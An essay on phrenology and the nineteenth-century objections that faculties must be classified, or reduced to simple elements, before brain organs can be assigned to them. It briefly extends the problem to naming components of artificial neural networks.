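# Matching parts of a neural system to psychological faculties: the phrenology critique and its modern forms

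## Phrenology and what it claimed

Franz Joseph Gall (1758–1828), a German-born physician working in Vienna, developed phrenology, a theory of mind and brain, in the 1790s. It held that the brain consists of many separate organs, each of which produces one faculty, such as benevolence, caution or the love of children. A faculty here is a mental power that we ascribe to a whole person, as when we say that someone remembers, takes care or loves their children. The theory also held that a larger organ gives a stronger faculty, and that an examiner can judge the size of a person's organs from the shape of the skull.

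Some nineteenth-century critics of phrenology argued that even a correct map of the brain's organs would add nothing to psychology, because someone must first decide what the faculties are, and looking at brains cannot settle that. Scientists gave up phrenology long ago, but critics now raise the same objection against neuroscientists who assign mental functions to brain regions and researchers who give psychological names to parts of artificial neural networks.

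### How Gall found his organs

Gall traced the idea to his schooldays, when he noticed that classmates who learned by heart far more easily than he did had large, prominent eyes. He noticed the same thing at a later school and again at university. Young's *Mind, Brain and Adaptation in the Nineteenth Century* quotes Gall's account of the reasoning that followed. If memory had an outward sign, he thought, other talents might have one too. His medical teachers taught him much about muscles and viscera but nothing about the parts of the brain, and he came to think that heads might differ in shape because brains do. On this view, prominent eyes meant that an organ of verbal memory behind the eye socket had grown large enough to push the eyeball forward.

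Philosophers of the time studied the mind largely by introspection, the observation of one's own conscious states. Gall thought that the general powers they listed could not explain why one person differs from another, so he deliberately studied other people and animals. He went to prisons, schools and asylums, took plaster casts of heads and bought animal skulls. He also bribed street boys to inform on one another and set them to fight, so that he could compare the heads of the brave and the timid. People in Vienna grew nervous, and according to *Phrenitic*, an unsigned encyclopaedia article of 1842 that reprints a hostile essay of 1818, the emperor's elderly librarian put a clause in his will to protect his head from Gall.

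Gall usually started from a person with a marked trait. Two men in Vienna, for example, were known for extreme indecision. Gall stood behind them in a public place and saw that their heads were very large at the upper back on both sides, which gave him his first idea of an organ of caution. He then found support in wary animals, including the stag, the mole, and species that post sentinels, such as the chamois and the crane.

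Gall sometimes found a bump first and then looked for a trait to match it. He noticed one at the back of women's heads and found a similar one on the skulls of children and monkeys. For five years he searched for a faculty that all three shared, and he used to put the question to his lecture audiences. A clergyman at one lecture remarked that monkeys are much attached to their young, and Gall decided that the bump was the organ of the love of offspring, although children have no offspring. The organ was small in the cuckoo, which does not rear its young, and very small in 25 of 29 women who had killed their infants. No count for other mothers is given, so it is impossible to tell whether 25 in 29 is unusual.

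Gall did change his mind about particular organs. *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum* (Eling and Finger, 2019) compares several physicians' published accounts of his early lectures. At that stage he placed at least four faculties in the lower parts of the brain, including a "vital force" and the choice of food, and he later dropped all of them except the reproductive instinct. But he had no procedure under which an observation would have obliged him to drop an organ. As Young remarks, Gall could find observations that supported a hypothesis, but he could not falsify it.

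The critic in *Phrenitic* goes through the excuses a phrenologist can make when a man's skull and character don't match. If the man has the bump for a trait but lacks the trait, the phrenologist can say that education taught him to suppress it, that no occasion has brought it out, or that his other faculties have overpowered it. If he has the trait but lacks the bump, the phrenologist can say that the neighbouring organs have grown up around the organ and hidden it, that the examiner's touch is not practised enough, or that the trait comes from training and not from nature. If all else fails, the phrenologist can loosen the meaning of the faculty's name until the case fits. These excuses cover every possible combination of head and character, so no combination counts as evidence against the organ.

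Gall assigned the reproductive instinct to the cerebellum, the smaller structure beneath the back of the brain, partly because bulls, rams and stallions have thicker necks than the females. The French physiologist Pierre Flourens then used ablation, which means removing or silencing a part to see what changes. He operated mainly on birds and concluded that the cerebellum coordinates movement. Gall replied that ablation is imprecise and leads to misguided conclusions, and he continued to place the reproductive instinct in the cerebellum. He was right that ablation is imprecise, since a knife rarely removes exactly one structure, but neck width was weaker evidence than Flourens's experiments.

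### What Spurzheim and Combe changed

Johann Gaspar Spurzheim, who became Gall's assistant in 1800 and broke with him during the following decade, expanded Gall's list of 27 faculties to 33 and sorted them into feelings and intellect. He divided the feelings into propensities and sentiments, and the intellect into faculties for knowing and faculties for reflecting. He also renamed and redefined some of Gall's faculties. Gall had called one organ "murder", after the behaviour of the people in whom he found it. Spurzheim renamed it Destructiveness and defined it as a propensity to destroy by any means and with any object, so that it covered pinching and biting as well as assassination. Gall's organ of "educability" became Individuality, the faculty that gives us knowledge of external things. Spurzheim left both organs in the same place on the head.

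George Combe, an Edinburgh writer, wrote *Elements of Phrenology* for people who wanted to learn something of the subject without spending much time or money on it. *Elements of Phrenology* defines a faculty as "a particular power" that the mind exercises through particular organs, and the term covers feelings as well as intellect. In Combe's account, the mind itself is simple, and an organ is the material instrument through which it enters one kind of state. When a person in distress excites the organ of Benevolence, for example, the mind feels compassion. Several organs acting together produce mixed states. Someone insulted before an august assembly may feel offended dignity from Self-Esteem and a desire for revenge from Destructiveness, while Veneration and Cautiousness hold him back.

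Combe added organs of his own, including Wonder and Eventuality (which takes notice of events, the things that verbs describe), bringing the numbered list to 35. He also set out tests for deciding which faculties were primary. His table of contents is more tentative than the porcelain heads that people associate with phrenology, with question marks after two organs and one further region labelled only "Unascertained".

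| Faculty | Combe's class | Supposed effect | Place on the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philoprogenitiveness | propensity | love of offspring | back of the head |
| Destructiveness | propensity | urge to destroy, above all to kill | just above the ears |
| Cautiousness | sentiment | doubt, hesitation, fear | upper back, on both sides |
| Benevolence | sentiment | kindness and compassion | upper forehead, in the middle |
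| Tune | perceptive faculty | perception of musical tone | sides of the forehead |
| Language | perceptive faculty | learning and remembering words | behind the eye |
| Causality | reflective faculty | tracing causes and effects | upper part of the forehead |

Combe held that size measures power only when temperament, health, exercise and excitement are equal. In his account, a brain of the "lymphatic" temperament, which goes with a round soft body and a sleepy eye, would do far less than a brain of the same size with the "nervous" temperament, which goes with fine hair and thin skin. Such conditions are reasonable, since the strength of a muscle also depends on more than its bulk. Combe also described the right test, which is to compare brains that agree in temperament and exercise but differ in size. The test was hard to carry out because examiners judged temperament by hair, skin and build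 and, by Combe's own account, seldom met a pure case. When a head didn't fit the theory, a phrenologist could generally find some difference of temperament to explain it.

### Three claims in one doctrine

Phrenology made at least three claims: that the shape of the skull shows the shape of the brain, that different parts of the brain have different functions, and that these functions are the ones on the phrenologists' list. The claims have fared differently, though people who attack or defend phrenology often treat them as a single claim.

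The claim about the skull is false, at least at the scale the phrenologists needed. They argued that the bones of the head form around the growing brain and adapt to it, much as ribs give way to the pressure of an abscess. Anatomists answered that the skull varies in thickness, so the bumps on its outside often don't line up with the hollows on its inside. Parker Jones, Alfaro-Almagro and Jbabdi (2018) tested the matter in *An empirical, 21st century evaluation of phrenology*, using magnetic resonance images of the heads of 5,724 people aged 45 to 78. The images came from UK Biobank, a British research project that also holds questionnaires and cognitive test results for its participants. Software extracted the outer surface of each head, aligned it with the others and computed its curvature at 40,962 points, smoothing the result over about half the width of a fingertip.

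They then made two comparisons. For the first they chose stand-ins for 23 of Gall's 27 faculties: the number of lifetime sexual partners for the reproductive instinct, for instance, and the number of words beginning with "s" that a person could produce in a minute for verbal memory. They had to leave out about half of the 23, mostly those that depended on occupations such as poet or banker, because too few participants qualified. For the rest they looked for a relation between the trait and the curvature at each point, allowing for age and sex, and corrected for the chance findings that so many comparisons are bound to throw up. Nothing reached statistical significance. For the second they compared the curvature of the scalp with the amount of folded cortex, the brain's outer layer, lying underneath. The relation was very weak, and it was strongest around the face, where most phrenologists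 had no organs. (The published figures for the strongest relation disagree: 0.025 per cent of the variance explained, but 97.5 per cent unexplained, which would leave 2.5. Either is tiny.)

The comparison of scalp with cortex is more telling than the comparison of scalp with traits, because it does not depend on which traits were chosen. Parker Jones and colleagues admit that several of their stand-ins for Gall's faculties are jokes. Beef-eating represents the organ of murder, and the number of cars in a household represents larceny. A failure to find bumps for beef-eating would not have worried Gall much. He could also have objected that the participants were too old, at an average age of 62. He and Spurzheim advised examiners to keep to people in the prime of life, because the brain shrinks away from the skull in old age. Still, these objections would not have lifted the burden of proof,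 which was always on the phrenologists.

The claim that different parts of the brain have different functions has held up much better. Localisation here means that a given function depends more on one part than on others. Phrenologists supported it by analogy with other organs, noting that the liver never secretes urine and the kidneys never secrete bile. They also observed that talents are uneven. A fine painter may be a bad musician, which would be strange if one undivided organ did everything. Finally, they cited injuries, such as the stroke from which the botanist Broussonet recovered with his prodigious memory intact, except that he could no longer recall proper names or nouns.

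Contemporary critics were unpersuaded. *Phrenitic* answers one analogy with another, pointing out that a single stomach digests both meat and vegetables. It also cites collections of cases in which damage to every part of the brain had, in one patient or another, seemed to leave the mind unaffected. In *Phrenology Examined*, Flourens accepted that the understanding resides in the brain, which he called nothing new, but found "perhaps nothing true" in the idea that each faculty has an organ there. Later findings supported the general idea of localisation but counted against the phrenologists' map. The French anatomist Paul Broca connected the loss of speech with damage to a particular area in 1861, and Carl Wernicke, in Germany, published further work on language and brain injury in 1874. Their language areas lie roughly around the ear, far from the organ of language that phrenologists had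 placed by the eye. Researchers still dispute how sharply functions divide between regions, but Young counts localisation as Gall's one indisputable contribution outside pure anatomy.

Nobody now defends the list of faculties as Gall, Spurzheim or Combe left it, but many of its entries, including maternal behaviour and numerical ability, have become subjects of research again. Parker Jones and colleagues pair some of the old faculties with findings from brain imaging. They match Cautiousness with activity in the nucleus accumbens (a small structure deep in the brain) that correlates with harm avoidance, and Number with activity in the angular gyrus, towards the back of the brain, that correlates with skill at arithmetic. They conclude that the phrenologists' faculties and modern functions do not differ in kind. Young, however, thinks a full table of such pairs would be "an elaborate pun",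 because the terms have changed their meaning since Gall's time. He seems right to be wary, because the pairings show that scientists are still interested in caution and arithmetic, not that some region has caution as its function.

One can therefore accept localisation and still reject every proposed list of faculties. Even if a region were reliably larger in kind people, it might do something that kindness and many other activities draw on, and "benevolence" would then be a poor name for its function. Better scanners do not remove this difficulty, because it concerns how functions are named.

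The same difficulty can arise without a brain, for the same reason. An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and applies a fixed rule to the sum. The result, called the unit's activation, passes to units in the next layer. During training, an automatic procedure gradually adjusts the weights until the network does its task well, for example predicting the next word of a text. The programmers choose the task and the arrangement of units, but they do not decide what each unit will respond to. They can record every activation for any input and change any of them, which no physiologist can do with a living brain. A component is any part of a neural system, natural or artificial, that someone proposes as a unit of explanation. It may be a region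 of the cortex, a single artificial unit or a pattern of activations across thousands of units. A researcher who calls such a pattern "caution" has the same problem Gall had, which is to explain why that word correctly describes what the component does.

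## Whether faculties must be classified before organs can be found

Several of phrenology's nineteenth-century critics held that nobody could learn the correct classification of faculties from the brain. In 1845 the London physiologists Robert Todd and William Bowman accepted that the surface of the brain is the main physical agent of the intellect, but they rejected the phrenologists' list of faculties. In a passage that Young quotes, they wrote that many of the supposed faculties were only phases of larger powers, and that the psychologist must settle which faculties are fundamental before the physiologist can locate any of them in the brain. Other critics went further and held that once the psychologist has done this, listing the faculties' locations adds nothing to the classification.

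This is the classification objection, and it has three steps:

1. To assign an organ to a faculty, an investigator must be able to tell when the faculty is at work, or in whom it is strong.
2. The investigator can tell this only from consciousness, or from a psychology built on consciousness.
3. Therefore the assignment of organs presupposes a classification of the faculties, and adds nothing to it.

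John Bascom, a professor at Williams College, counted the study of bodily organs as an indirect aid to psychology in his textbook *The Principles of Psychology* (1873), along with the study of language and history, but he thought people expected far too much from it. He wrote that someone could look at a brain until he went blind and, without introspection, not have even the beginnings of a science of mind. A bump on a skull is not by itself a sign of benevolence, so the examiner must already have the idea of benevolence before he can connect it to the bump.

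Bascom did not believe that anyone had found a real connection between a faculty and a place in the brain, but he said that even if someone proved one, psychology would need consciousness "as much as ever". He also warned that if psychologists had divided the mind's powers wrongly, the same mistakes would reappear on the map of the skull, and nothing about the skull would prevent it.

### Telling when a faculty is at work

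An investigator almost certainly needs some way to recognise a faculty before he can look for its organ. Dod made this point in *Phrenology* (1838), a review of two lectures against phrenology by the anatomist Thomas Sewall, using one of Combe's own remarks. Combe had said that each organ has a "form and appearance" by which a practised examiner can make out its boundaries on a living head, and that phrenology would otherwise have no foundation. Dod replied that each mental quality needs a form and appearance too. An examiner has to tell real feeling from pretence and one motive from another for every person whose head he uses as evidence, and any mistake about the person's character would combine with any mistake about his skull. Dod thought little of the founders' methods. Besides bribing boys, they asked people to describe their own virtues and faults, took the word of friends and gossips,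 and brought in porters and coachmen, drunk and sober, to provoke them into quarrels.

When critics cited patients whose minds seemed unharmed by brain damage, the phrenologists themselves argued that it is hard to judge how strongly a faculty shows itself before and after an injury. Dod pointed out that it must have been at least as hard to judge when they were deciding where the organs were. To find the organ of benevolence, for example, they had to identify people who had a great deal of it, which they could not do if they were unable to tell whether a patient had lost it.

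Anatomy could not make up for this. An anatomist who dissects an eye can see that it casts an image on the retina, and infer what the eye is for. Dod found nothing comparable in the brain. An adult's brain is firmer than a child's, but nobody could explain why firmer tissue should be better at reflection. He argued from this that no one had shown the brain to be the organ of thought. Later evidence went against him on that point, but he was right that the appearance of a piece of brain does not reveal which mental power it serves.

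Phrenologists thought they could get round this problem by using disease to tell the faculties apart. If a person goes mad on one subject and stays sane on all others, they argued, one organ must be sick and the rest healthy. Dod answered with a case from the French physician Philippe Pinel. A Parisian mechanic believed that he had been guillotined with several other people, that the judges had then repented and ordered his head put back, and that he had received someone else's by mistake. He showed no other sign of madness. He did not doubt that he was still the same person, so the fault could not lie in a general sense of personal identity. Dod said that, by the phrenologists' reasoning, there must be an organ whose only task is to assure us that our heads are our own.

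The mechanic's illness shows that something went wrong, but one could describe it as a fault in recognising his own head, in perceiving his own body, or in weighing evidence about unlikely events. Each description suggests a faculty of a different breadth, and the illness doesn't show which is right. Dod thought the phrenologists' grounds for separating faculties would let them keep dividing faculties until there were as many as there are thoughts and feelings.

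Another of his arguments is weaker. He calculated that the number of ways to pair thirty-five faculties with thirty-five places has forty-one digits, and concluded that it would take ages upon ages of observation to prove any one arrangement correct. The arithmetic is right, but an investigator could place one faculty at a time instead of testing whole arrangements, which leaves 1,225 pairs of a faculty and a place. The calculation also depends on the list of thirty-five being correct. If the list is in doubt, the investigator does not know how many pairs there are to test.

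### Whether only consciousness can tell

Bascom argued that the recognition of a faculty must rest on consciousness. He held that we learn about everything through either the senses or consciousness, and that mental events take place only within consciousness, while physical events take place outside it. In his view, a change in the brain is a physical fact, like a change in the liver, and cannot reveal what a mental state is. He therefore rejected unconscious mental processes, which the Scottish philosopher William Hamilton accepted. If Hamilton was right, a person cannot detect some of his own mental processes through consciousness, and psychologists have to infer them from what he does, as they now routinely do.

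Bascom did not follow his own principle strictly. He divided the mind into knowing, feeling and willing, as many philosophers had since Kant, but he grouped desire with the feelings, whereas Kant and Hamilton had grouped it with the will. He argued partly from the way people talk, since we call a desire strong or weak, as we do an emotion. He also argued from ordinary conduct, where someone may badly want a thing and be too proud to ask for it. These are sensible arguments, but they draw on facts that anyone can observe. Moreover, the three philosophers had all examined their own minds and still disagreed about one of the main divisions, so the classification that was supposed to come before the map was unsettled.

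Gall had raised a different objection, that the philosophers' general powers could not explain why people differ. He did not deny that everyone has attention, judgement and desire. But in a comparison Young quotes, he pointed out that a naturalist who knows only that all bodies have weight and take up space cannot tell gold from copper. Gall thought psychology needed faculties whose presence or absence distinguishes one species from another and whose proportions distinguish one person from another.

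The history of the older faculties gave Gall some support. Medieval writers usually placed sensation and imagination in the brain's front cavities, reason in the middle one and memory at the back. Young relates that when later anatomists turned to the solid parts of the brain, writers kept the same faculties and gave them new places. In 1784 the Viennese physiologist Prochaska still expected to find separate organs for understanding, will, imagination and memory, but admitted that nobody knew where they were. A critic of phrenology could take the survival of the list as proof that finding where faculties are located teaches us nothing about them, but it equally suggests that no observation could change the philosophers' list.

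Gall's reply answers the claim that classification must come from consciousness, but not the claim that it must come before the search for organs. He proposed classifying faculties by comparing how people and animals behave, and many of his faculties came from such comparisons. But when he separated women who cared for their children from women who had killed theirs, he was doing psychology before he had examined any skulls.

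Gall's faculties also had a defect that he criticized in other people's. Young compares his explanations to Molière's joke about the physician who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-producing power. Saying that a woman loves her children because she has a strong faculty of loving children is no better. Gall would have added that she has a large organ, and if someone could measure the organ without knowing anything about the woman, that would be a real discovery. But it would be the discovery that this part of the brain goes with this kind of behaviour, and the word "faculty" would add nothing to it.

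Combe sometimes classified faculties by introspection. In *System of Phrenology*, he proposed a test for separating what the sense organs do from what the brain does. He argued that nobody can make his ear or eye work by an act of will, so whatever we can recall cannot depend on the sense organ alone. According to Combe, if someone strikes a table with a hammer, a listener with a musical ear can later recall the note but not the noise. He concluded that the noise belongs to the ear and the note to the internal faculty of Tune. Similarly, someone who has held a square object can recall its shape but not the feeling of it against his hands, so Combe attributed the perception of shape to an internal faculty rather than to touch.

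These examples are a problem for anyone who defends phrenology as an alternative to introspection. The phrenologists had an organ for Tune, but Combe set the limits of that faculty by asking himself what he could and could not recall, without examining skulls. This test is also not very reliable, since many people would say that they can recall a noise perfectly well.

The French philosopher Auguste Comte gave the critics a more radical reply. He founded positivism, the view that real knowledge comes only from the methods of the sciences, and he wanted the study of mind to belong to biology. He argued that the mind cannot observe itself at work, because the same mind would have to do both the thinking and the watching. If he was right, the critics had required all psychology to begin with a classification that nobody could ever produce, and phrenology, which relied on outward observation,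 was at least the right kind of inquiry.

The usual answer is that we can examine a state of mind just after it has passed. A man in a rage may be unable to study it, but a minute later he can remember what it was like and what set it off. His memory may be wrong, but so may that of a naturalist who writes up his notes in the evening. Mill defended introspection against Comte in *Auguste Comte and Positivism* (1865), and scholars still argue over whether he understood Comte's position. On one reading, Comte was objecting to a philosophical exercise he called inner observation, modelled on Descartes's solitary meditations, and not to ordinary noticing that one is angry. If so, his argument does not apply to the self-knowledge needed to classify faculties. Comte would also have had to explain how an observer could tell that someone else is angry, since people can hide or fake anger.

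John Stuart Mill had stated his position more cautiously in *A System of Logic* (1843). He held that no one could use the laws of the nervous system to deduce the order in which mental states follow one another. Psychologists would have to study that order directly, "for a long time at least, if not always", and there was therefore a separate science of mind. They were to use experiment as well as observation, and Mill warned them never to undervalue physiology, because the laws of mind might turn out to follow from more basic laws. Mill also had a stake in the dispute. Guillin, who studied the letters that Comte and Mill exchanged about sexual equality, connects Mill's reply to Comte's phrenology with his defence of associationism, a rival psychology that explained complex mental states by the association of simpler ones.

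### Whether organs can correct the classification

Combe answered the objection by saying that the phrenologists' classification was provisional. Young reproduces a passage in which the Scottish psychologist Alexander Bain quotes Combe as saying that a correct classification would be impossible until all the organs, and the basic function of each, were known. In *System of Phrenology* Combe likewise kept Spurzheim's grouping of the intellectual faculties for the sake of uniformity, although he thought it had faults. But there he wrote that an accurate arrangement must wait for a more complete analysis of the faculties, and he did not mention organs. In both places he seems to have been thinking more about how to sort the faculties into classes, such as propensities and sentiments, than about which faculties exist, so he conceded less than it appears.

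The general idea is nevertheless sound, as Gall's example of gold shows. People could recognise gold by its colour and weight long before anyone knew its chemistry, and without this rough skill they would have had nothing to test. They sometimes mistook iron pyrites (fool's gold) for gold, and chemical tests corrected such mistakes. Chemistry therefore improved the classification of metals, even though prospectors had to pick out the nuggets first.

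An investigator may need a classification to start with but can still revise it later. The first two steps of the classification objection, even if we grant both, support only the need for a starting classification. To conclude that organs add nothing, a critic also has to show that no discovery about organs could ever be a reason to change the list. Bascom tried to show this by remarking that mistakes in the list reappear on the map, but they are bound to reappear only if careless map-makers insist on a separate place for every name. Suppose a psychologist wrongly lists courage on land and courage at sea as two faculties. If courage had an organ at all, investigators who looked for the two separately would arrive at the same place twice. They would then have some reason to suspect a single faculty under two names, though not a conclusive one, because one part of the brain might do two jobs.

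The phrenologists usually did insist on this, so Bascom's warning applies better to them than to brain mapping in general. For example, when Spurzheim redefined Gall's organ of murder as Destructiveness, he had no evidence from the skull about which definition was better. The same freedom made it easy to build ordinary prejudices into the science and then present them as results. Comte believed that women were naturally inferior in intellect, and Guillin finds that Comte's commitment to phrenology was a crucial part of his case for this.

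Combe did once use an organ to support a psychological claim. When we look in a mirror, our reflection seems to be as far behind the glass as we are in front of it, and no effort will make it appear on the surface. Combe took this as evidence that our perception of distance is innate, since a learned ability could presumably be unlearned. But he had heard of people with perfect eyesight who did see their image on the surface of the glass, and to whom a painted valley looked flat. He wrote in a footnote that he had met two of them, and that both had a deficient organ of Size. Introspection could hardly have settled the matter, because each of us knows only our own way of seeing. If an organ of Size had existed, and many more such people had turned out to have a small one, this would have contributed to the psychology of vision. But Combe had only two cases, and he felt the heads himself, expecting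 to find a small organ.

More often, a change in the psychology led to a correction of the map. Spurzheim had added a faculty of Weight, which was supposed to give us our ideas of heaviness and resistance and to have its organ along the eyebrow. In 1861 Bain redefined it as a general sense of muscular effort, involving the arms, hands and most of the body. He thought it very unlikely that the organ of such a broad faculty could be a slight swelling in a quarter of the eyebrow. Young notes that Bain had not examined brains or skulls. He had redefined the faculty on psychological grounds and inferred from this that the phrenologists had put its organ in the wrong place.

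In 1845 physiologists knew very little about what the different parts of the brain's surface do. Todd and Bowman had reported that injuries to it caused neither pain nor any disturbance of movement. It therefore made sense for physiologists to wait for psychologists to classify the faculties. Bain lived to see much better evidence. In 1870 Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig reported that they could produce movements by applying electricity to certain areas of the surface, and David Ferrier, a former pupil of Bain's, later mapped such areas in animals. This kind of localisation did not depend on introspection, because an experimenter can see a leg move. But it concerned movements, and a leg movement does not show whether an animal is brave.

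Bain wrote in 1891 that these inquiries "have added nothing to the explanation of our intellectual workings". He called introspection the alpha and omega of psychology and thought it covered ten times as much ground as all other methods combined. But he allowed that the new work might be the beginning of great results for both psychology and physiology. His complaint was about what the experiments had achieved so far, which is a much weaker claim than Bascom's view that even a perfect proof would not advance psychology.

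### The case of combativeness

Combativeness, the phrenologists' name for the propensity to fight, is one of three faculties that Bascom singled out as absurd. Gall had called it self-defence, and his evidence included street boys he set to fight. Suppose an investigator repeats this with better instruments. He provokes a large number of boys, separates those who fight from those who walk away, and finds that one part of the brain is reliably larger in the fighters. As the critics said, he needed a way to tell the groups apart, but he could do that by watching who fought, without introspection.

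The investigator still has difficulty saying what the part does. One boy may fight because he is angry, another because he is afraid of looking like a coward, and a big boy because he expects to win. The part might have to do with anger, concern for reputation, confidence, or a high tolerance for pain, and any of these could make it larger in the group that fights. If the investigator calls it the organ of Combativeness, he is only repeating the rule he used to sort the boys.

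The investigator could ask the boys why they fought, which would rely on their introspection. He could also change the circumstances. If a boy fights in front of his friends but walks away when nobody is watching, reputation is probably part of the reason. If he fights smaller boys and avoids larger ones, confidence may be involved. Such experiments are psychology, and the investigator must do them before he can give the part a better name, so Todd and Bowman were right to that extent about the order of work. But the experiments don't depend on reports of consciousness, so they would also work on animals that cannot report anything.

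Suppose he then goes back to his measurements and finds that the part is large in boys who start fights, but no larger than usual in boys who fight only when cornered. Until then he had counted both as combative and had no reason to treat them separately. Now he has a reason to look for other differences, such as whether the same things calm both kinds of boy, or whether both become less ready to fight as they grow up. If he finds some, he may well replace one faculty with two. He had to be able to tell the two kinds of boy apart before he could notice the result, but he learned from the brain that the distinction was worth following up.

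## Whether a faculty must be a simple element of mind

The investigator of the fighting boys ended by replacing one faculty with two. He might have to divide those again later, and he would need a rule for when to stop. Some of phrenology's critics held that division should continue until only the simple constituents of mind are left, because only these can have organs. According to this elements objection, looking for the organ of benevolence is like looking for brass among the chemical elements. Brass is real, but it is a mixture of copper and zinc. The objection would stand even if everyone agreed on how to classify the faculties, because the faculties they agreed on could still be mixtures.

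### Bain's three conditions

Alexander Bain set out the objection in *On the study of character* (1861), where he spent about 125 of the 344 pages going through the phrenologists' faculties one by one. He was not hostile to phrenology. At seventeen he had joined a class in Aberdeen that was studying one of Combe's books, and he still thought the phrenologists had shown better than anyone before them how much people differ. He also credited them as the first to argue prominently that the mind depends on the brain in everything it does.

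Young quotes a passage in which Bain wrote that a faculty must be definite in itself, distinct from every other faculty, and one of the primitive components of the mind. Otherwise, Bain held, observations connecting it with a place in the brain are "nugatory", or worthless.

The first two conditions are easy to defend. If a faculty is vague, two examiners will choose different people as examples of it. If two faculties overlap, the same people will serve as examples of both, and nobody can tell which faculty a bump on their heads corresponds to.

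Francis Jeffrey had already described such overlaps in 1826, when he attacked phrenology in the *Edinburgh Review*, which he edited. He argued that no clear boundaries separate benevolence, philoprogenitiveness (love of offspring) and adhesiveness (attachment to friends). Combe replied the same year in *Letter from George Combe to Francis Jeffrey, esq*.

Examples that support Jeffrey are easy to find. A woman who takes in the orphaned daughter of an old friend may do it from pity, loyalty or fondness for children, and she may not know which. A phrenologist could say that all three organs were active, since Combe allowed organs to act together. But to tell the three faculties apart, he would first need people in whom only one was strong, such as a man who is devoted to his own children and indifferent to everyone else's troubles. Such men exist, but that doesn't settle whether they have a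 separate power of loving their children or the same kindness as other people, directed at fewer people.

An 1842 article in the Encyclopaedia Britannica raised a similar difficulty about the organs. Phrenologists put very different organs side by side on the same fold of the brain, with no visible line between them. The writer asked what the tissue in the middle was for, and what a function halfway between benevolence and imitation could be. This argument is weaker than Jeffrey's, because later electrical experiments on animals found neighbouring points that produced different movements with no visible line between them.

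Bain's third condition, that a faculty must be primitive, is the most contentious. Suppose that quarrelsomeness comes from either abundant energy or a hot temper, and that only energy has an organ. Then some quarrelsome people will lack the bump over that organ, and some energetic people will have it but never quarrel. A phrenologist would explain away both kinds of exception, but Bain would say that the phrenologist had been looking for the organ of the wrong trait.

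But the phrenologist's observations would still have some value. Quarrelsome people would have the bump more often than others, so he would have found a real connection and given it a misleading name. Bain did not always insist on the third condition. According to Young, Bain accepted the places the phrenologists assigned to sex, language, benevolence, colour and tune, and he praised their analysis of musical ability. These faculties are probably not all simple, and language almost certainly isn't.

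### How Bain revised the list

Bain thought the phrenologists had sometimes made several faculties out of materials that a single sense could supply. He reduced six or seven of them, including Form, Size, Locality and Order, to "the ocular sensibility, optical and muscular". In his psychology, moving a muscle produces a feeling separate from the five senses, so an eye gives us both sensations of light and feelings from the muscles that turn it. On an account of this kind, we see that a plate is round by combining a patch of colour with the feeling of running our eyes around its edge, and we see that it is large by feeling our eyes travel further. If shape and size both come from these two sources, they do not need separate organs in the brain.

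Young finds some of these reductions far-fetched and objects that Bain ignored the other senses and the intellect. He is right, since people born blind learn shapes and sizes by touch, and anyone arranging a shelf of books has to think about what to order them by.

Bain also thought the phrenologists had spread one element over several organs. He believed we are born with a store of energy that makes us move before any sensation prompts us to. The German physiologist Johannes Müller had traced the will back to the aimless movements of the unborn child, and Bain built on this. In his account, some of a child's random movements bring pleasure and others pain, and the child gradually learns to move on purpose. People differ in how much of this energy they have, and Bain made it the first element of character.

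Bain complained that the phrenologists had divided this energy among Firmness, Combativeness, Self-Esteem, Veneration and Concentrativeness (the power of keeping the mind on one thing). His evidence was that they used nearly the same words to describe organs in different parts of the head. This is a better argument than the one about the eye, because anyone can check it by reading the descriptions, without first accepting his theory of energy. If nobody can tell the description of Firmness from that of Combativeness, a phrenologist who examines a stubborn man's head cannot know which of the two organs it is evidence for.

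Bain suggested that the energy might be located at the back of the crown and the parts on either side. The phrenologists had put five organs there, including Firmness, Self-Esteem and Cautiousness. Cautiousness is an odd organ to include in a region for energy, since very cautious people often do nothing.

### Character and mind

Bain concluded that phrenology was "at best but a science of character" and not the science of mind its supporters claimed to have. A science of mind, for Bain, describes what everyone has in common, such as the kinds of sensation and emotion, the way one thought calls up another, and the growth of the will. A science of character describes how much of each element a particular person has, so it depends on the science of mind to identify the elements. Mill had asked for a science of character deduced from the laws of mind, and Bain was trying to supply it.

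Gall complained that the philosophers' general powers could not explain why people differ. Bain answered, in effect, that they could if people had them in different amounts. He admitted that anyone who studies the mind in general is liable to overlook individual differences, and may deserve blame for it. To support his answer, he had to show that his own elements of mind could account for recognisable people.

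Bain divided the mind into energy, emotion and intellect, and for each he described a type of person in whom it was strongest. The Spectator's review, *Mr. Bain on the Study of Character* (1861), called his criticism of phrenology acute and generally sound, but it rejected this division. The reviewer argued that none of the three can exist without the others, because every emotion takes some energy and involves noticing some difference, which is the work of intellect. Bain's example of the emotional type was the politician Charles James Fox, but the reviewer thought Fox's feelings were at their finest where he governed them with energy.

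Elements that always occur together can still be distinct. A colour always has both hue and brightness, but either can change while the other stays the same. The review still raises a practical difficulty for anyone looking for an organ for each of Bain's elements. Such a researcher could never examine a person who had emotion but no energy, and would have to rely on differences in proportion, which are much harder to judge.

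### James on the love of children

William James gave the objection its best-known form in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), which has the same title as Bascom's book. Suppose I ask why I like children, and a phrenologist tells me that I have a large organ of philoprogenitiveness. James replied that this only renames what I asked about. He wanted to know what mental elements philoprogenitiveness consists of, and how a part of the brain could be its organ.

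He thought a proper answer required three sciences. A science of mind would reduce complicated faculties, such as the love of children, to their elements, and a science of the brain would find out what the brain's elements do. A third science would then work out which mental elements correspond to which brain functions. The phrenologists had tried to match mind and brain before anyone had analysed either.

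James did not analyse the love of children in that chapter, but one could begin by listing what it involves. A father who loves his children picks out their voices in a crowd, enjoys their company, is upset when they are hurt, remembers what frightens them and tolerates their noise. These traits don't always occur together. One parent may wake at the slightest whimper but find games boring, while another plays happily all afternoon and sleeps through the crying. A phrenologist might credit both with a strong faculty of "philoprogenitiveness", yet there may be no part of the brain that is large in both. Even if there were, we could not tell from the faculty's name whether that part contributed sharp hearing, pleasure or patience.

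James analyzed the faculty of language. To speak, we need images of things, ideas of their qualities, and a memory for words. A word we hear must call up its idea, the idea must call up the word, and the image of the word must set the tongue and lips moving. Reading and writing require other abilities as well. James concluded that speech uses nearly all the elementary powers of the mind, so that an organ of language would have to be an entire brain in miniature, and the faculty itself a *homunculus*, or little man.

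He took this complaint further with a passage from the German philosopher F. A. Lange, who compared the phrenologists' faculties to a parliament of little men, each constantly pressing a single idea. The phrenologists had wanted to get away from the soul, a ghostly thing that explained everything but that nobody could explain, and they had ended up with forty souls. Lange also told of some peasants who listened to their pastor explain for hours how a locomotive works and then told him that there must be a horse inside.

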